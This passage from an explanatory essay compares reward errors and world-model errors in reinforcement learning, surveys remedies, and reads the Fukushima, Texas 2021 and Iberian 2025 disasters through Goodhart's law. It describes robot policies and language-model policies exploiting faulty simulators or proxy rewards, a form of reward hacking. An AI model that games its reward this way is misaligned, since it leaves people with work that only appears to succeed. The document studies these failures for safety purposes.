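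Errors in environment models are a current problem in robotics, where developers use video-prediction models to train robots and estimate their success rates. In an example from *WoVR* (2026), the predicted video shows a successful grasp but the real robot misses. *HaWMPO* (2026) explains that such errors bias the rewards, so a robot can learn to exploit the errors instead of learning actions that work.

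*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the size of this error by comparing predicted success rates with those in a standard simulator. It tested four robot policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. For the baseline world model, the predictions fitted the line

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

The model would predict a success rate of about 9 percent for a policy that never succeeded, but its prediction for a policy that always succeeded would be almost exactly right. The errors were largest for the worst policies, so they could hide a failure. An improved model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

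Exploitation doesn't always happen. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) used its learned model only for short sequences of steps and found that the model tended to underestimate the real reward. Sequences of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards on one simulated task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. It attributes this to the short prediction horizon and to replanning after every step.

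*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides a theory of when exploitation is possible. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the reverse is true in reality. It proves that, among any sufficiently rich set of policies, a model that ranks policies differently from reality will reverse at least one pair, leaving aside cases where every policy is equally good. The reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a reversal larger than ε:

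H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest error in the model's probability for any event at the next step, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If the designer tolerates reversals of up to one point and δ is 1 percent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps.

### Do the two errors produce the same curve?

Wrong rewards and wrong environment models can cause the same failure. Suppose a robot earns v points for carrying a cup at speed v, spills it with probability 0.01v² and should lose 50 points for a spill. Its true expected score is v − 0.5v². One designer sets the penalty at 25 points. Another sets the right penalty but trains the robot in a simulator where spills are half as likely as in reality. Both robots learn to maximize v − 0.25v². As training raises the speed from 0 to 2, each robot's true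 expected score rises to 0.5 and then falls to zero.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also shows mathematically that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward reverses the same ranking in the real environment. The converse is false. For example, if the reward depends only on which button an agent presses, a designer can reward the wrong button, but no error in the model of what happens afterwards would change the ranking.

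The proof constructs a reward that reverses the order of one chosen pair of policies, but that reward may rank every other policy quite differently from the faulty model. The proof therefore doesn't imply that training with the reward and training in the model would go wrong at the same point or by the same amount.

Errors in an environment model can also build up in a way that reward errors do not. Suppose a robot must complete 20 steps without a mistake and has a 90 percent chance of success at each, which gives it a 12 percent chance of finishing. If a learned model is equally likely to put the chance per step at 85 or 95 percent, its estimate for each step is right on average, but its average prediction for the whole task is 20 percent. Reward errors that average zero would leave the average predicted score correct. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Training in Imagination*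 that, for one common training method, zero-mean noise in the reward makes training less precise but does not bias its direction. This does not hold for a reward model that always overrates the same answers, because that error does not average out.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition can be used to compare the two kinds of failure, but only with a change. When only the environment model is wrong, the two rewards are identical for every state and action, so their correlation is 1 however bad the model is. The natural alternative is to correlate each policy's total reward in the model with its total reward in reality. Roboticists already use something similar. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes testing whether a simulator ranks policies in the same order as real trials, and *DreamTrue* reports a rank correlation of 0.937 between its predictions and the standard simulator's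 results.

A high correlation among existing policies meets only the first half of the definition. The second half requires optimizing a policy inside the model and comparing its real performance with a reference policy's, which the same survey calls the most stringent kind of test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommendation algorithms come closest to meeting both halves, but only in a simulation of an invented user.

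It is therefore plausible that true performance rises and then falls under both kinds of error, but the evidence is much stronger for wrong rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and Karwowski and colleagues tracked the true reward as optimization pressure increased. Muratore and colleagues' robot experiments provide clear evidence of a large gap between simulated and real performance, but not of a rise and fall. A direct comparison would start from the same policy, train one copy with a wrong reward and another in a wrong environment model, and measure the true performance of both throughout training.

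### Do the same remedies help?

In principle, stopping early can help in both cases, and the cup-carrying robot should stop at the same speed whichever designer made the error. But Muratore and colleagues' stopping rule for robots works differently from Karwowski and colleagues'. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulated conditions and compares it with reference policies trained on other sets. If the candidate might be doing much worse than the references, the procedure adds conditions and trains again. It therefore stops when the designer has sampled enough conditions, not when optimization is about to do harm, and it doesn't test whether less training in a single faulty simulator would have been better.

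Evidence supports using a shorter planning horizon against both wrong environment models and wrong rewards. *When to Trust Your Model* found that it limits the build-up of errors in a learned environment model. Karwowski and colleagues found that, in experiments where the environment was exactly right, drops in true reward were less severe when agents gave less weight to the future.

Penalties for moving too far from familiar behaviour help with wrong rewards, but the choice of distance matters. In the insulin simulation, small changes in dosing can eventually produce very different glucose levels. A penalty on changes in the actions left patients no better off than under the reference policy. A penalty on changes in how often the policy led to each state and action raised the true score from −72.6 to −47.6. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the true reward must improve if the proxy, measured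 in standard deviations, rises by more than

√((1 − r²)χ²)

where r is the correlation between the rewards and χ² measures how far these frequencies have moved. If r = 0.9 and the new policy favours situations that are on average twice as common as before, χ² is 1 and the proxy has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations.

For language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that a penalty based on relative entropy had the same effect as stopping early: it kept the policy from going as far past the peak in true score, but did not raise that peak. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the χ² penalty did slightly better than the usual one, with a true score of 16.94 compared with 16.81.

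Agents that learn from a fixed set of past data use similar penalties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats model exploitation as a form of distribution shift and describes uncertainty estimates as an important defence. Designers can use these estimates to penalize actions that lead where the model is uncertain. *HaWMPO* gives less weight to predicted sequences that look unreliable. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), checking that the model has enough data for a prediction does not by itself show that the policy will do better in reality.

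Laidlaw and colleagues call the resemblance between these methods and their own superficial, because one problem comes from missing data and the other from a wrong reward. Their guarantee holds regardless of why the proxy is wrong, so this difference alone doesn't rule out a common remedy. But the guarantee depends on the true frequencies of states and actions. A designer who calculates them in a faulty world model may wrongly conclude that a policy stays close to familiar behaviour.

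An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, can reveal uncertainty about either a reward or an environment. If ten models give an answer different scores, or give different predictions of where a robot will land, the designer has a reason not to trust any one of them. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found later that year that ensembles did not eliminate it, because the members can share the same errors. For example, ten reward models trained on labels that leave out drownings will all leave them out too, and ten flood models trained on the same dry decades may all underestimate floods.

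More data helps with both wrong rewards and wrong environment models, provided it concerns the part that is wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, while more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. The paper also calculates, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting training into four rounds, each with fresh labels and a new reward model, would raise the gain in gold score at the old peak to about 2.4 times its previous size.

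Roboticists use the same strategy for learned environments. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) recommends collecting more real data and retraining the model whenever a policy exploits it. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), a few real trials were enough to adjust the range of simulated conditions. Starting with a very wide range made training harder and more likely to fail.

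New data can also make a model more pessimistic without making it more useful. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that adding recent failures to a robot model's training data reduced its excess optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model then gave lower values to successful actions as well as failed ones. The paper also found that better predictions did not reliably lead to better control.

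The need to know whether the reward or the environment model is wrong is clearest when people supply the data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) corrects world models using judgments of which of two predicted sequences is more realistic. In the experiments, a computer program made these judgments in place of people. With 1,600 judgments aimed at the transitions where the models were least certain, the prediction accuracy of models of a 10 by 10 maze rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. The experiments did not measure how well an agent then performed in the maze.

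Suppose one predicted route reaches the exit in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that a person asked which route is better at the task may choose the shorter one, which would reinforce the error. If asked which route is more realistic, the person would choose the longer one. The same person's feedback can therefore make the problem worse or better, depending on whether the designer asks about the goal or the environment.

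More data can improve a learned reward trained on correct labels, much as it can improve a learned environment model, but a hand-written reward that leaves out part of the goal has to be rewritten by someone. The proxies in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* improved with more data because the gold model's labels contained the information the proxies lacked. In the traffic simulation, the designer rewarded average speed instead of commuting time, and more traffic records would not correct that.

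## Which kind of failure do real infrastructure disasters show?

Most of the evidence about real infrastructure comes from official inquiries, each into a single failure. Researchers can't rerun a disaster with a higher sea wall, the way they can retrain an AI system and change only its reward. Inquiries into a nuclear accident in Japan and into blackouts in Texas and in Spain and Portugal are detailed enough to compare with the four views.

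### Four questions about a failure

Was the assumed distribution, P, wrong? Did the designers tune the system to P, and would a less tuned one have done better? Did the design change the shocks? Did somebody know better but have too little reason to act?

A failure fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law if it happened because the designers tuned the system to the wrong distribution of shocks, and the causal form if the system changed the shocks it faced. If the designers would have built the same system knowing the true distribution, its fragility was a tradeoff for performance. An owner who knows the odds but won't bear most of the damage has a different objective from the public's, and a better forecast may not change what that owner builds.

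One disaster is weak evidence that the assumed distribution was wrong. Suppose 500 plants each have a wall that a flood should overtop only once in 1,000 years. If every estimate is right, floods will still overtop about ten walls in 20 years.

In practice P is often a list of events. Nuclear engineers call the events that a plant must withstand its design-basis events. Designers have to protect against everything on the list but may ignore other events, as if their probability were zero.

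After a disaster, underinvestment can look like tuning. In the earlier two-shock example, the tuned design loses 1 under the common shock A and 9 under the rare shock B. A neglected design might lose 9 under both. After B the two look the same, but the neglected design has no gap, because its expected loss is 9 whatever the probabilities of A and B. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look at how the system performed under ordinary shocks. Ignored warnings can also lead to the same damage, and an investigator can usually find them only in documents from before the disaster.

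### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The working reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically, and diesel generators started when the outside power supply failed. Within an hour a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the electrical switchgear, and three reactors later melted down.

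TEPCO's original 1960s design assumed a tsunami 3.1 metres high, and in 2002 the company raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami that reached the plant was 14 to 15 metres high. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), the Japanese government's investigation committee found that TEPCO had estimated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. The company had not used this estimate in its defences.

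The design height looked too low even before the disaster. *Lessons from Fukushima*, published by the campaign group Greenpeace International, describes a 2007 study in which a TEPCO team estimated a 10 percent chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more over 50 years, or about one every 475 years. The American Nuclear Society states that designers of American plants consider the most severe natural events of the last 10,000 years, a period in which TEPCO's estimate implies about 21 tsunamis of at least 6 metres.

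Parts of the design do look tuned. TEPCO cut the site, originally a bluff about 35 metres high, down to 10 metres where the reactors that melted down would stand. The American Nuclear Society mentions easier access from the port as a reason. Lower ground also made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling and let TEPCO build on firmer rock, which helps in an earthquake. The plant withstood the shaking much better than the water, as a tuned design would. The Japanese parliament's inquiry did not rule out earthquake damage to one reactor, but other investigators found no sign of significant damage.

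But the original design mostly left a wide margin above its forecast. The reactor buildings stood about 7 metres above the assumed tsunami height of 3.1 metres. Only some equipment, such as the seawater pumps at 4 metres, was close to the assumed height.

The nearest thing to a comparison is the Onagawa plant, further north. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that a tsunami of about the same height hit Onagawa, which survived. Its owner had expected a tsunami of about 3 metres but chose a site 14.8 metres above the sea. This left nearly 12 metres to spare, so Onagawa was less closely fitted to its forecast than Daiichi. However, some of its engineers had argued for a high site because they knew of a great tsunami in 869, so they may simply have had a better P than the official one.

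Only one of Daiichi's 13 emergency diesel generators could still supply power after the flood. It was air-cooled, stood on higher ground than most of the others, and kept two of the six reactors safe. A more varied set of generators might therefore have helped even without a better tsunami forecast.

Excavating the bluff at the plant site increased the loss that a given tsunami would cause but did not make a tsunami more likely, so the causal reading does not apply.

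The parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that could and should have been foreseen. After the 2008 estimate, TEPCO asked a professional society of engineers to study the question further, and gave the regulator the figure only four days before the tsunami. TEPCO argued that the estimate was a trial calculation based on a hypothetical earthquake. Even so, the evidence points more to TEPCO putting aside a warning than to an exhaustive search for the best design under P.

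Heeding the warning may not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, partly because the real tsunami was larger than the 2008 estimate implied and came over a different side of the site. A wall built to that estimate would probably not have kept the water out. It would have been another design tuned to a specific forecast. No one could observe how a plant with more general protection, such as watertight rooms and generators spread across the site, would have fared.

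### Texas, February 2021

In the week of 14 February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants across Texas just as people needed more heating. The state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered 20,000 megawatts of blackouts to keep the whole grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

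ERCOT had prepared an extreme scenario for that winter, with demand based on the cold weather of 2011.

| | Extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | About 67,200 MW | About 76,800 MW, by ERCOT's estimate of demand without the blackouts |
| Generation out of service | About 14,000 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |

The last figure comes from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids. The inquiry and ERCOT's scenario did not count outages in exactly the same way, but the comparison shows that the scenario underestimated lost generation by more than it underestimated demand. Demand exceeded the scenario by about 9,600 MW and lost generation exceeded it by about 20,000 MW, so roughly two thirds of the unexpected shortfall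 came from the power plants.

P was therefore wrong, but a better weather forecast would not have kept the plants running. The inquiry found that 81 percent of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures the unit's owner had said it could withstand. These outages reflect an error in the loss function L, which assumed protection the plants did not have.

Some features of Texan plants reflect tuning. Many have boilers and pipes in the open air, which saves the cost of a building and lets heat escape in summer but leaves the equipment vulnerable to cold. Even so, the blackout looks more like underinvestment than highly optimized tolerance, because the owners could have reduced this weakness without creating a comparable one elsewhere. Insulation, heated pipes and removable windbreaks protect equipment from frost without making it much worse in summer.

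They had also received this advice before. After a 2011 freeze caused blackouts in Texas, a federal inquiry recommended better protection against the cold. The regulator's chairman, Rich Glick, said in 2021 that those recommendations "were not acted on", according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC, NERC call for greater industry preparedness to prevent winter outages*.

The wholesale market gave owners an incentive to prepare. During the crisis the price stood at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for most of four days. A 500 MW plant that ran for three days at that price would have produced electricity worth $324 million. Readiness would have been worth about $32 million a year to an owner who expected one such freeze every ten years, and about $3 million a year to one who expected it every hundred years. The incentive therefore depended on the owner's forecast. It also left out much of the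 public's loss, since owners did not pay for deaths in unheated homes. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

The blackouts also made the shortage worse by cutting electricity to some gas wells and processing plants that supplied fuel to power stations. This is the kind of causal effect that forced sales have in a financial crisis. However, much of the gas supply had started to freeze before the blackouts began.

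El Paso, in the far west of the state, is a rough comparison. Its utility invested in winter protection after 2011, and in 2021 only a few thousand customers lost power, for a few minutes. But the cold there was less severe than in 2011, and El Paso belongs to a different grid, which could draw on power from other states.

If ERCOT's grid had lost only the 14,000 MW of generation in the scenario, another 20,000 MW would have been available, about as much as the operator had to cut. This suggests that ordinary winter protection would have prevented most of the blackout, but it doesn't prove it, because some plants stopped for lack of gas and would have stopped even with good insulation.

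### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the whole of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the outage as the first blackout in Europe caused by overvoltage and finds no single root cause.

Grid operators control voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Generators lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. For example, a plant generating 100 MW might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, so the voltage rises even if it is already too high.

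Shortly after 12:32 the voltage began to climb. A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW went offline near Badajoz, followed almost immediately by another 928 MW in several provinces. Each time generation disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused further disconnections.

High voltage was a familiar problem, but the planning set did not include a chain of disconnections caused by it. Operators plan to the N-1 criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single important component. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the operators' calculations that morning showed the grid met this criterion. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says the events far exceeded it.

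A criterion based on single losses can badly understate the danger when one loss causes the next. If three plants each have an independent 1 in 100 chance of tripping in a given hour, the chance that all three trip is 1 in a million. If the first plant's trip gives the second a 1 in 2 chance of tripping, and the second does the same to the third, the chance is 1 in 400.

The emergency defences had a similar limitation. According to the trade magazine POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. The automatic system disconnected customers as planned but could not stop an overvoltage cascade. Even on the official incident scale, fast overvoltage counted as minor. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026),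 which reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds.

Of the three cases, this one shows optimization most clearly. Each day Red Eléctrica calculates which conventional plants must run to keep the grid within its limits, and Spanish rules favour the cheapest sufficient set. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that, according to the utilities' association, the grid had the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the kind that conventional plants provide, on 28 April. The association represents companies that Red Eléctrica blames, so it has an interest in this argument. Balkan Green Energy News reports a Spanish government finding that one of the ten units scheduled the day before became unavailable and that Red Eléctrica did not replace it in time.

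Red Eléctrica says its calculations always assumed that every plant would follow the voltage rules. Several conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and the government inquiry found that some even produced it. The schedule therefore suited plants that behaved differently from the real ones. It resembles Doyle's controller, which can fail if the motor is slightly stronger than the designer assumed.

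The panel's simulations suggest that spare capacity would have helped only if it was of the right kind. POWER reports that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

Portugal, which limited its grid to 420 kilovolts, provides a partial comparison. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while some Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 and others up to 440. Those generators had a margin of 5 kilovolts at most, compared with the 15 or 20 they would have had under Portugal's limit. No Portuguese generators disconnected until 12:33:18, but Portugal's grid collapsed together with Spain's, so a more cautious limit in one country was not enough to protect it.

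The operators' actions helped create the high voltage. About half an hour before the blackout, and again about 15 minutes later, power on the grid began to oscillate. French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this lightened the load on the lines and so raised the voltage. When the voltage was low during the oscillations, they had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power. By 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to switch on the rest by hand. Protecting the grid against oscillations had made it more vulnerable to overvoltage, much as in Carlson and Doyle's theory.

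Yet much of the weakness could have been avoided without sacrificing performance. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, notes that the renewable plants could have helped control the voltage but nobody required them to. Red Eléctrica had identified this gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, an engineer explains that conventional plants also had little reason to do better, because they faced no penalty for failing to provide reactive power.

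The Iberian blackout therefore fits the causal reading better than Fukushima or Texas does, since the grid's own responses produced most of the disturbance that made it collapse. Some evidence also suggests that operators had tuned the system too closely to a faulty model. But old rules and slow approvals, which involve no optimization, explain part of the thin margin, and the panel's simulations can't show how much each factor contributed. Some plant owners told the panel that they had no records of early disconnections, so even the start of the cascade is partly uncertain.

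Responsibility is also still in dispute. The panel did not assign any. González (2026) reported in October, in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, that the regulator wanted the operator to exercise more control over the power stations that restart the grid after a blackout. The regulator also warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. On the day of the blackout, attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, which had to wait for electricity from their neighbours.
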